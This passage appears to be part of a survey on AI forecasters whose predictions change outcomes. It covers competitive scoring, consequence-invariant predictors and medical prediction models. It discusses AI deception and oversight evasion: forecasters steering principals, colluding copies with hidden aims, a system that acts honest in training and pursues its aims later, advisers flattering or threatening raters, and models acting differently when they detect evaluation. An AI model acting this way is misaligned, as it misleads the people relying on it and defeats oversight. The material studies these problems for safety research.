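On average this equals (p − q)², even if n is 2. An honest forecaster then has an expected penalty of 0 on both easy and hard questions, so it no longer gains by steering the principal to action 2. It doesn't lose by doing so either, because nobody scores its forecast for action 1.

The same penalty could apply to a single published forecast, and it would remove the reward for announcing that a bank run is certain. But to apply it, the newspaper would need several outcomes that followed the same forecast under the same conditions. It would not have these if it were forecasting for only one bank, though a hospital might have enough similar patients.

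### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. Suppose there are n forecasters and the principal takes action a. Forecaster i's expected score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [1 / (n − 1)] × Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(pⱼ, q),

where pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for action a, q is the true distribution of outcomes after that action, and s is the expected score under an ordinary strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike. With two forecasters, each gets its own ordinary score minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero.

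A forecaster can't change what its competitors report, so for any given action, the amount subtracted from its score is constant. It therefore does best by reporting honestly about the action the principal takes. If all the forecasters are honest, a more predictable outcome raises every ordinary score by the same amount, and a less predictable one lowers them all equally. These changes cancel in the subtraction, so no forecaster gains by changing the outcome.

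The principal also needs a way to choose when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Applied to Othman and Sandholm's example with two forecasters, this gives:

| Forecaster 1 on actions 1 and 2 | Forecaster 2 on actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | Forecaster 1's expected score |
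|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | −0.22 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | 2 | −0.25 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, forecaster 1 repeats the earlier lie. The principal believes forecaster 2 about action 1 and takes it, so the lie is checked against the outcome and forecaster 1 loses. In the third row, forecaster 1 gets the principal to take action 2 by exaggerating its prospects, and is then penalized for the exaggeration. In the last row, both forecasters lie and the principal takes the worse action, but either forecaster could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth about action 1. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no forecaster would gain by changing its report alone.

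Hudson proves that this holds generally. If all the forecasters know the true chances, in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, though a small lie may not hurt them. A large lie is risky because a competitor can make the misreported action look good enough that the principal takes it, and then profit from the liar's error.

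A principal who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the actions that are good enough. Under mild conditions, this makes honesty strictly best for every action the principal might take. Chen and colleagues' method has to include every action in the random choice, however catastrophic, but Hudson's can leave out any action the principal would refuse to take.

The competition also makes long lists of actions manageable. The principal can divide the list in half, ask for a forecast of what would happen if the action were chosen from each half, keep the half with the better forecast, and repeat. A list of 1,024 actions then takes ten comparisons. Lists can get long because the actions need to be specific enough that a forecast can influence the outcome only through the choice of action, as with the diner's lunch.

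Hudson's uniqueness theorem concerns scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike. Such a rule produces these incentives for every consistent set of preferences a principal might have only if it is zero-sum in the sense of the formula above, apart from an optional term that depends only on the competitors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in. The theorem doesn't rule out Boeken and colleagues' repairs, because one favours some outcomes and the other needs several cases for each score.

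### Tests in a toy environment

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true chances of each outcome. A simulated principal with random preferences usually took actions that looked good but sometimes took others. Training adjusted each model to improve its score, including any improvement that came from changing the principal's choice, so the models had a strong incentive to manipulate the principal.

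The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of the competition. In one, a model competed against a fixed copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, the researcher randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts, which then competed.

Under ordinary training, the models became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. In both versions of the competition, accuracy across all actions and the principal's results kept rising. Hudson reports that these differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

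The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competing against an identical copy had much the same effect as removing the reward for changing the principal's choice, which is like training on historical data alone. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward did. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts about an action differ, the more accurate one gains if the principal takes that action, and that this helps training escape a bad pattern.

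The results held under several changes to the setup, including averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score, adding more competitors and first training the model on historical data. They are good evidence that the incentives work as the theory predicts when training follows them directly. They are little evidence of how a language model would behave when forecasting real events, since the environment was tiny and the model could influence the principal only through eight sets of probabilities.

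### Objections to the competition

The theorem assumes that the forecasters share the same information, and the incentive to manipulate returns if they don't. Suppose the principal averages two forecasts for each action. Both forecasters know that action 1 has a 50% chance of success, but only forecaster 1 knows that action 2 has a 25% chance. Forecaster 2 knows nothing about action 2 and so gives it 50%. If forecaster 1 is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, the principal takes action 1, and both forecasters score 0. If forecaster 1 says 20% for action 1, the averages are 35% and 37.5%, the principal takes action 2, and forecaster 1 gains 0.13.

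Hudson replies that this is less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, and that slight differences between the forecasts in the experiments did not lead to dishonesty. Those differences were random, though, so neither side had a lasting advantage to exploit. Hudson also searched for a rule that works when forecasters hold private information, and came to doubt that one exists.

Forecasters might also collude. This can't raise their total score, which is always zero. Hudson shows that some cooperation helps when there are three or more forecasters and the principal averages their forecasts. If one forecaster misleads the principal into a worse action, the others can together overrule it and score higher because of its error. But these results cover only forecasters that care about their scores. Two copies of a model that had acquired some other aim in training, such as preventing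 a particular bank from failing, could give the same false forecasts without lowering their scores. Hudson hopes that models are less likely to acquire such aims if they gain nothing from changing outcomes.

The forecasters must also expect the principal to keep to the decision rule. A principal who sees one forecast of 20% and another of 50% may not want to ignore the lower one, especially if the action is dangerous. Hudson answers that other rules also work. With two forecasters, the principal can average the forecasts if their preferences meet a standard condition of rational choice, which anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies. With any number of forecasters, the principal can pick one at random and follow its advice.

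Competition can make matters worse if the forecasters can influence the outcome by means other than their forecasts. Suppose two delivery forecasters both have access to the booking system. One gives a 10% chance of lateness, and the other says 99% and postpones the van. Under the quadratic score, the first earns −0.62 and the second about 1.00, so the second wins by 1.62. Without the postponement, its forecast of 99% would probably have lost. A forecaster gains nothing in this competition by making the world more predictable for everyone, but it gains a lot by making its rival wrong. Hudson's method therefore needs the same restriction as the counterfactual oracle, which is that the system can only give answers.

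Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind the newspaper example, has pointed out that two forecasters with the same information allow a simpler scheme. One system recommends an action, and the principal rewards it according to how well the action turns out. The other forecasts the action's outcome, and the principal rewards it using a proper scoring rule. The recommendation comes first and the principal follows it, so the forecaster can't gain by changing the choice. The scheme also works when the two systems have different information.

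Hudson replies that rewarding good results requires the principal to specify how good each one is, which is often hard. Oesterheld answers that the principal needs to rate only the outcome that happens, after it has happened. In Hudson's scheme, the principal has to compare whole probability distributions, which may be harder and may reward forecasts that merely look attractive. Hudson's strongest point against rating afterwards is that an outcome can change what the principal wants, or the principal's ability to report it honestly. A capable adviser might then earn a high rating by flattering or threatening the principal.

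Which scheme is better depends on whether people can safely reward a system for a particular result. A hospital can rate a recovery fairly easily, and would welcome an adviser that aims for recovery. An election office could not reward any system according to who wins, so Hudson's competition would suit it better.

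## Predictors trained to have no stake in the outcome

Competition and careful scoring control what a forecaster gains from its reports, but a developer can also reward influence by accident. Suppose a shipping firm runs twenty delivery forecasters, one per depot, and trains them only on past deliveries. Every month it replaces the four with the worst records with copies of the four with the best. One forecaster happens to word its warnings so alarmingly that staff give up on any van it predicts will be late, so its warnings nearly always come true and the firm copies it to other depots. Within a year most of the twenty may be delaying vans, though no forecaster planned this and the firm never meant to reward delays.

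A rule about a system's intentions would not cover this case because the system has none. The rule would have to cover how the firm trains and selects its forecasters.

### Selection without a plan

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection on very small learning systems. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

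In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error.

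The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a whole point in the next. A learner that maximises only its present reward should therefore defect every time.

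Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often began to give up present reward for future reward, even though the scoring had not changed. More frequent replacement made this more likely.

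The effect appeared even when selection happened after every round, so it is not fully explained by selection taking account of a longer period than ordinary training does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is already receiving the benefit, so picking learners by their present reward favours those that cooperate. They found similar behaviour without any selection among learners, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, the algorithm kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it gave no weight to future rewards.

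Their remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that any benefit a learner created would go to another. The shipping firm could likewise move its forecasters between depots every day. Rotation brought the behaviour close to its original level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Rotation did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Users in this simulation became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and they used the service less if they disliked its choices. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

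The experiments don't show how often this happens in large AI systems. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the recommender simulation made some change in users inevitable. They do show that a developer can't tell from the scoring rule alone which incentives a system will act on.

### What past data leave open

The shipping firm could avoid this kind of selection by training one forecaster on past deliveries and never comparing it with others. But *underspecification of oracle ai* describes a different problem with this approach. Past data contain no case in which the system's forecast affected the outcome, so training on them cannot determine what the system will do when its forecasts have an effect.

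For example, at least three kinds of forecaster would fit the newspaper's records of past bank runs equally well:

- One reports the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast.
- One looks for a forecast that will still be correct after people read it, which could be 10%, 60% or 90%.
- One looks for the forecast with the best expected score, which is 100%.

On past data they all give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only once the newspaper starts publishing.

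The data also don't determine when accuracy is measured. A delivery forecaster might maximise its expected score when it makes the forecast, or its actual score once the outcome is known. The second kind would score better if it delayed a van after predicting that the van would be late. Over many questions, a system that maximises its total accuracy benefits from being asked many easy questions, while one that minimises its total error benefits if people stop asking.

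There is some reason to expect training to produce the harmless kind of predictor, because a system that reports its own estimate has less to compute than one that also searches for a better-scoring report, and on past data the search gains nothing. But nobody has a reliable way to ensure that training produces the harmless kind, or to check that it has.

A capable system with its own aims might also behave like an honest forecaster throughout training and pursue those aims afterwards. One reply is that training would have to pass through less capable versions first, which would sometimes try to influence events at the wrong time, lose accuracy and be corrected. This seems plausible, but the correction might make the system better at judging when to pursue its aims instead of removing them.

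### No reward for consequences

Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail compares releasing an answer with abstaining, also propose a rule for training the guardrail's predictor. The training objective, the update method and the choice among saved versions must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor based on the effects of its released answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

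The rule forbids the most natural way to choose a forecaster, which is to see how well its forecasts turn out. The newspaper could not keep whichever version of its forecaster had the best record since publication began, because that record might include bank runs the forecasts had started. It would have to compare versions on a fixed set of past data.

The predictor can still learn about the consequences of its forecasts. Training may penalize it for misjudging how likely a bank run would be after a 90% forecast, but not for causing the run. Events after publication may also enter the data for later training, like any other events. Next year's predictor may then learn from a bank run that this year's forecast started, and it will need to recognise the forecast as one of the causes.

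The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and the fixed data. Before training, a process called contextualization separates facts from people's claims. If a bank's chairman says that the bank is sound, the data include the fact that he said so on a certain date, and the predictor must still estimate whether the bank is sound. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people's statements and the aims behind them. Today's forecasting agents would not qualify because they start from ordinary pretrained language models, which the design excludes.

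The predictor also has to account for its own effect on events without gaining from it. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains how training could achieve this. It comes from LawZero, the organisation Yoshua Bengio founded to build the system it describes. In training, the system would estimate how likely an event would be if it gave the answer q, for many values of q, regardless of the answer it would really give. The newspaper's predictor would estimate the chance of a run after a forecast of 10%, after one of 90%, and so on, without choosing between them.

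According to Fornasiere and colleagues, evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. Past data contain little evidence about them, for the same reason that those data do not determine how the forecaster will behave. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

### Shuffling the future

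A list of forbidden training signals doesn't define what it means for a predictor to have no preference. Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that a system with a goal treats two outcomes differently even when they are otherwise equal. They think an ordinary classifier has no such preference, but a classifier does if its designers arbitrarily give one class double weight.

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a test. Let P₀ be the prior, which gives the probability of every event before the predictor sees any data. A shuffle σ exchanges possible worlds with one another, but only worlds that share the same past, and it leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every question it can answer,

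Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

Here x is the assumption in the question, y is the event to be predicted, and σx and σy are the same statements after the shuffle. Suppose a fair draw tomorrow decides whether the red van or the blue van leaves first, and the vans are otherwise alike. A shuffle can swap the two results along with everything that follows from them. An invariant predictor must then make the same predictions about the red van if it leaves first as about the blue van if that one leaves first.

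The Bayesian posterior always passes this test. The data D concern the past, which a shuffle leaves alone, so

P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D).

A half-trained predictor usually won't be invariant under shuffling, because its errors won't be perfectly symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be invariant instead. If training would change one predictor into another with a certain probability, it must change the shuffled version of the first into the shuffled version of the second with the same probability.

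Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but training gives the first a higher mark because its answers make the red van leave first. Swapping the vans turns the first predictor into one whose answers make the blue van leave first, and its mark falls. An invariant training process would give the same marks after the swap, so this one is excluded.

Invariance doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything is invariant. The test is also limited to equally likely futures. If the evidence gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, no shuffle can exchange its failure with its survival, so the test can't directly detect a preference between those two outcomes.

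### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the test with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, the predictor gives the probability that the marker will go right. If that forecast is between 25% and 75%, the marker goes right with exactly that probability. Any forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy alone doesn't stop the predictor from steering the marker.

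The relevant shuffle is a mirror that swaps left and right. It preserves the prior because the random steps are symmetrical and the example treats every possible forecast as equally likely in advance. Invariance then requires, for every position z,

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The forecast has to be 50% at zero. If it is 70% at position 2, it has to be 30% at position −2. The table applies this condition to three ways of steering. The third is not in the paper but follows from the same equation.

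| Position | Forecast of "right" when steering towards +3 | When steering towards 0 | When pushing away from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Passes the mirror test? | No | Yes | Yes |

An invariant predictor therefore can't steer the marker towards +3 from both sides, because if it pulls towards +3 when the marker is on the right, it must pull equally hard towards −3 when the marker is on the left.

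Bengio and colleagues point out that the mirror test does not rule out steering the marker towards zero, because the mirror leaves zero where it is. Pushing the marker outwards also passes the test. When the marker is away from zero, either kind of steering makes each step more predictable and raises the expected quadratic score from 0.50 to 0.625. The mirror test therefore permits influence that accuracy scores reward, as long as the influence is the same on both sides, so the ban on rewarding consequences has to prevent it.

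More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random draw after the predictor's release decides where it starts. Any position can then be exchanged with any other, so an invariant predictor cannot favour one. Real events rarely have such symmetries. Bengio and colleagues write that the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles exchange the event with others the predictor can describe, but they don't analyse this. They also say that invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs further work.

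### The safety theorem

The main theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous even with the guardrail in place. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering any question.

Now group all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, so that those in the same band fit the training objective about equally well. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the model's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within any band. Then, at every step of training,

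probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every band, and therefore also on average over all bands. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies.

The approach therefore depends on C and R being small, and in practice nobody can calculate either directly. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that, to cause serious harm, would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

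They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one model gives all the answers, so its errors are likely to be related. If it wrongly treated a certain kind of flattery as harmless, that one mistake might cause most of the 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare, partly because it would conflict with other things the predictor has to get right.

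The argument about C is that training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection used rewards that the learners' earlier actions had changed. Training on fixed data removes that connection between actions and later rewards. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if a feature that helps them fit the data also makes them dangerous. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

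The theorem is also meant for harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. One forecast can start a bank run, so the argument that dangerous predictors are rare is much weaker in that case. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or several predictors affecting one another, as could happen if two newspapers used the design for the same bank.

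### Choosing what to publish

The predictor only estimates what would follow each possible report, so something else has to decide which report to publish. Bengio and colleagues give this task to ordinary code outside the predictor. The code looks for a fixed point, which in the newspaper example is 10%, 60% or 90%.

The code must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is a lower predicted chance of harm, which would select 10%. The choice still affects whether the bank has a run, but depositors and regulators can see the reason for it. If the predictor searched for the best score instead, the reason would be hidden in the model.

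When there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues say the code can choose a report that comes close, but the closest report can be the more harmful one. Suppose the alarm reports whole percentages in the hospital where nurses treat only patients whose alarm is above 50%. If it reports 50%, the patients go untreated and their true risk is 80%, so the report is off by 30 points. If it reports 51%, they are treated and their true risk is 20%, so the report is off by 31. Code that minimised the inconsistency would report 50%, and 80% of the patients would deteriorate, when any higher report would have reduced that to 20%.

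Elections are harder because harm has no neutral definition. Two forecasts that would each be correct once published, but would help different candidates, may be equally consistent and fit past data equally well. An election office could pick one at random or publish neither. Either way, it would be making a decision about the election, but it would have announced its method in advance.

### Prospects for building one

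The design is still largely a specification. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their claims about accuracy assume enough data and computing power. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model comparable to the leading ones would cost billions. Wiblin reports criticisms that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than in theory, and that it might arrive too late to matter. Bengio responds to the second criticism that the danger is great enough to justify trying several approaches, even if none is guaranteed to work.

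The first criticism seems especially relevant to forecasting. A predictor could follow the training rule exactly and still misjudge how people will react to a report, because reactions are among the things it has the least data on. The code that chooses the report would then use wrong estimates, and the rule against rewarding consequences would not correct them.

### The design applied to the five cases

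The bank forecaster would no longer gain anything from a bank failure. It could tell the newspaper how much publishing its 70% forecast would raise the chance of failure, but if the newspaper published it anyway, depositors would still panic.

The delivery forecaster would have no reason to postpone a van, and on its own it would have no means to. But a firm might combine it with an agent that has access to email and bookings. If the firm judged the agent by how often the forecasts came true, the agent would have a reason to postpone a van that was forecast to be late. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat a predictor with no stake in the outcome as one safeguard among several. They would combine it with independent checks and monitoring, and with software that restricts an agent's tools and permissions.

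In the greenhouse example, the training rule removes the predictor's reason to switch on the lamp, but it doesn't help the predictor detect whether someone else has done so. Contextualization treats direct measurements as facts, so the data would have to record that the thermometer showed 30 °C, not that the air was at 30 °C.

The hospital alarm suits the design best. The predictor could give nurses one forecast with treatment and one without, and it would have no stake in whether the patient recovered.

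A developer could easily break the training rule by accident when training the evaluator. Suppose the developer trains several evaluators on fixed data and keeps the one whose grades best predict the next model's marks. If that model learned from the grades, the developer has selected the evaluator partly for its influence. Following the rule would prevent this selection, but it would not stop the next model from writing longer answers, because the rule covers how the developer trains the evaluator, not how the developer uses its grades.

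## Monitors and evaluators whose work changes what they watch

Hospitals install alarms so that nurses act on them, and developers grade models partly to make the next one better. A rule for such systems has to allow the influence people want from them. Their accuracy is also hard to check, because people who act on a prediction can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a hospital alarm estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% risk of deteriorating. Nurses treat 90 of them, and only 26 of the 100 deteriorate, so the alarm appears to have overestimated the risk by 54 percentage points.

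### Risk without intervention

One remedy is to have the alarm estimate the risk without treatment. Let Y₀ be 1 if a patient would deteriorate without treatment, and Y₁ be 1 if the patient would deteriorate with it. The alarm then estimates P(Y₀ = 1), which is 80% for these patients whatever the nurses do.

Under this definition, the alarm doesn't influence the quantity it measures. But neither does the bank forecaster, if it estimates the chance that a bank would fail if nobody read the forecast. Its forecasts could repeatedly cause bank runs without changing that chance. A rule therefore has to name both the quantity being estimated and the actual outcome the rule is meant to protect.

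The definition also makes the alarm hard to check, because nobody can observe Y₀ for a patient nurses treated. The hospital sees it only for the ten patients whose alarms nurses ignored, and nurses don't ignore alarms at random. If they skip the patients who look well, perhaps only five of those ten will deteriorate. The hospital would then put the risk at 50% and conclude that the alarm's estimates are too high, even if the average risk for all 100 patients was 80%.

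Retraining the alarm on these records would make it worse. The new version would learn that such patients deteriorate 26% of the time, and would report a 26% risk. Nurses would then stop coming, and the actual risk would rise back towards 80%.

The same gap in the records can hide mistakes in the other direction. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that once doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient because of a poor prognosis, nobody can learn whether the prognosis was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10% from ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If ECMO improved enough to save some of those patients, the records would not show the improvement, because none of them would receive the treatment.

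### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital's prediction model can harm patients without becoming less accurate. Accuracy here means discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

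In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

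The paper's main text gives no figures for this example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The table compares the centre with a hospital where half the patients have an 80% risk of deteriorating and half have a 10% risk. Before the hospital had an alarm, it treated nobody. With the alarm, nurses treat all the high-risk patients, which lowers their risk to 20%.

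| | AUC before | AUC after | Bad outcomes per 100 patients before | Bad outcomes per 100 patients after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | 0.60 | 0.71 | 50 | 60 |
| Hospital alarm | 0.85 | 0.60 | 45 | 15 |

In both places only one group's treatment changes. At the centre, the change harms the group that already had the worse prognosis. This widens the gap between the groups and makes them easier to tell apart, so the model appears to improve even though its use leads to deaths. At the hospital, the change narrows the gap, so the model appears to fail even though it helps patients.

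AUC can also rise when a model helps patients. If the cancer centre had treated nobody before, and radiotherapy helped the patients selected for it, the gap would widen because the better group improved. An examiner therefore has to know how the centre treated patients before it had the model. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects.

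Another common check is calibration, or whether events happen as often as the model predicts. This check would detect that patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive only 20% of the time, but it would also flag the hospital alarm. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, then either no treatment changed or the changes made no difference, so requiring the alarm to stay calibrated would rule out any alarm that changes outcomes.

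These proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so real cases will be more complicated. They still show that accuracy after deployment can't show whether a model helps. Yet according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European drug regulators recommend monitoring that centres on predictive performance.

### Withholding reports at random

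Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without access to the model. Comparing the two groups' patients then shows the effect of that access.

For the hospital alarm, suppose nurses without an alarm would notice and treat 10% of the high-risk patients anyway. Then 74% of those patients deteriorate without the alarm and 26% with it, so the alarm lowers the risk by 48 percentage points. "Risk without intervention" could therefore mean the risk without the alarm, which is 74%, or the risk without treatment, which is 80%. An examiner who compared the alarm's 80% with the trial's 74% would wrongly conclude that the alarm overstates the risk.

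Withholding alarms has a drawback, as erasing them does. Here it leads to 48 more deteriorations for every 100 alarms withheld. A hospital can avoid most of these deteriorations by running the alarm silently for a few months before anybody relies on it. If the hospital waits to run this trial until nurses have stopped checking patients themselves, the results will partly measure their reliance on the alarm. The same problem would arise with skippers who have given up their barometers.

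Randomising by caregiver or by ward also helps when patients share nurses. If alarms draw nurses to some patients, others on the same ward get less attention. Those without an alarm then do worse than they would on a ward with no alarms, so comparing them with patients who had alarms exaggerates the alarms' benefit. The problem is worse for the bank forecast, because depositors who don't see the forecast may still join the queue when they see others in it.

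For a system with other means of influence, such as the delivery forecaster, the random draw has to come before the system acts, and it has to block emails and bookings as well as the forecast.

### How many cases a test needs

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing for influence before anyone trains a model. Each case gets a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, people respond to the prediction, and a standard statistical test, usually chi-squared, compares the outcomes in the two groups. The coin toss matters because a real model would give higher alarms to sicker patients, who would deteriorate more often even if nobody read the alarms.

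Let α₀ and α₁ be the chances of the outcome after each prediction, and let s be their sum. For a chi-squared test at the usual 5% significance level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

If the two chances are 74% and 26%, as with and without the hospital alarm, the formula gives nine patients per group. If they are 30% and 28%, it gives about 3,950. Tests of these sizes would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula places the average result exactly at the threshold of significance. For an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, the hospital would need about 8,100 patients per group.

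Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where a given number of cases is too few to detect a model's influence. They suggest that when effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless some other method can detect its influence.

They tried the test on six standard datasets with simulated influence, and the results broadly followed their formulas. They also used real records from a Japanese fashion site, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records, which confirms that small effects need enormous samples. The fashion data are weaker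 evidence about forecasts, since a position on a page isn't a prediction.

The test can miss effects that cancel out. Suppose an alarm prompts nurses to give a drug that lowers the risk of deterioration from 50% to 30% for half the patients and raises it to 70% for the rest. Both groups in the test would deteriorate 50% of the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their method can therefore detect influence but can't rule it out. They also leave out delayed outcomes, such as an evaluator's effect on the next model.

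### Learning from recorded predictions

Sometimes existing records are enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), ask when they reveal what would have happened after a different prediction. Let X be what the model knows about a person, Ŷ its prediction and Y the outcome. The aim is to learn

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

Their method trains a second model to predict Y from both X and the recorded Ŷ. This generally fails when the first model always gives the same prediction for the same X. If a patient's temperature alone determines the alarm, the records contain no two patients with the same temperature and different alarms, so the second model can't separate the effect of the fever from the effect of the nurses' response to the alarm.

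Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the method can work in three situations:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so that similar people sometimes get different ones.
- The first model is more complex than the direct relationship between X and Y. If risk rises in a straight line with temperature but the alarm's formula is curved, a curve in the outcomes must come from the alarm.
- The predictions fall into separate categories. If the alarm sounds at 39 °C, patients at 38.9 and 39.1 are almost alike, so a sudden difference between their outcomes is probably due to the alarm.

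The last two also require that the effects of X and of the prediction add together. An alarm that helps old patients more than young ones would break this assumption.

In experiments on census data with simulated influence, when any one of these conditions held, the second model predicted outcomes under a new forecaster about as accurately as a model trained on that forecaster's own data. When none held, the second model did worse with the recorded predictions than without them. Adding past alarms to a hospital's data could therefore make its estimates worse unless one of the conditions holds.

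The method assumes that a forecaster affects each person only through its prediction about that person. It would miss the effect on a patient whose nurse is drawn away by a prediction about the patient in the next bed, and it would misjudge the effect of a delivery forecaster that also sends emails. It also requires a record of the predictions, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say few benchmark datasets include.

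### Models that react to a test

Evaluating an AI model can change its behaviour, because the model may recognise the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often state that an interaction is an evaluation, speculate about what it is testing, and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) defines evaluation invariance as the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An analysis of the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave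 little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

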